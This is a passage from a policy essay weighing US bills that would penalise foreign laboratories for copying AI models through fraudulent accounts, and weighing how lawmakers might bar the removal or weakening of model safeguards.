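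The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, criticises the House bill for relying too heavily on terms of service. It objects that these private contracts differ between companies and can change often, which makes them an unclear basis for federal sanctions. Critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. Finally, they want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each listed company, because officials might otherwise rely too much on what AI companies tell them.

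Limiting the bill in this way would weaken it only slightly. The narrower definition would still cover the laboratories that Anthropic accused of using fraudulent accounts. It would exclude an honest customer who breaks a term about training, but the developer could still sue that customer for breach of contract.

Hansen defends the House bill by arguing that it would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. That may be true, but neither bill requires officials to find that a copied model is dangerous, so a laboratory that preserved every safeguard would face the same penalties as one that removed them all. The bills protect American developers' lead over foreign competitors, and any gain in safety depends on how those developers use that lead.

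Legislatures can turn the weapons condition into law fairly easily, because they already punish people who build or help to build illegal weapons. The ban on removing safeguards is harder to turn into law. A general ban would cover researchers and people who accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. A legislature could instead forbid people to publish models without safeguards, much as California now does for image generators that don't label their pictures. That rule would be harder to enforce than California's, because inspectors can check whether a picture has a label, but even unmodified models refuse some harmful requests and answer others. Lawmakers would first have to decide how reliably a model must refuse.
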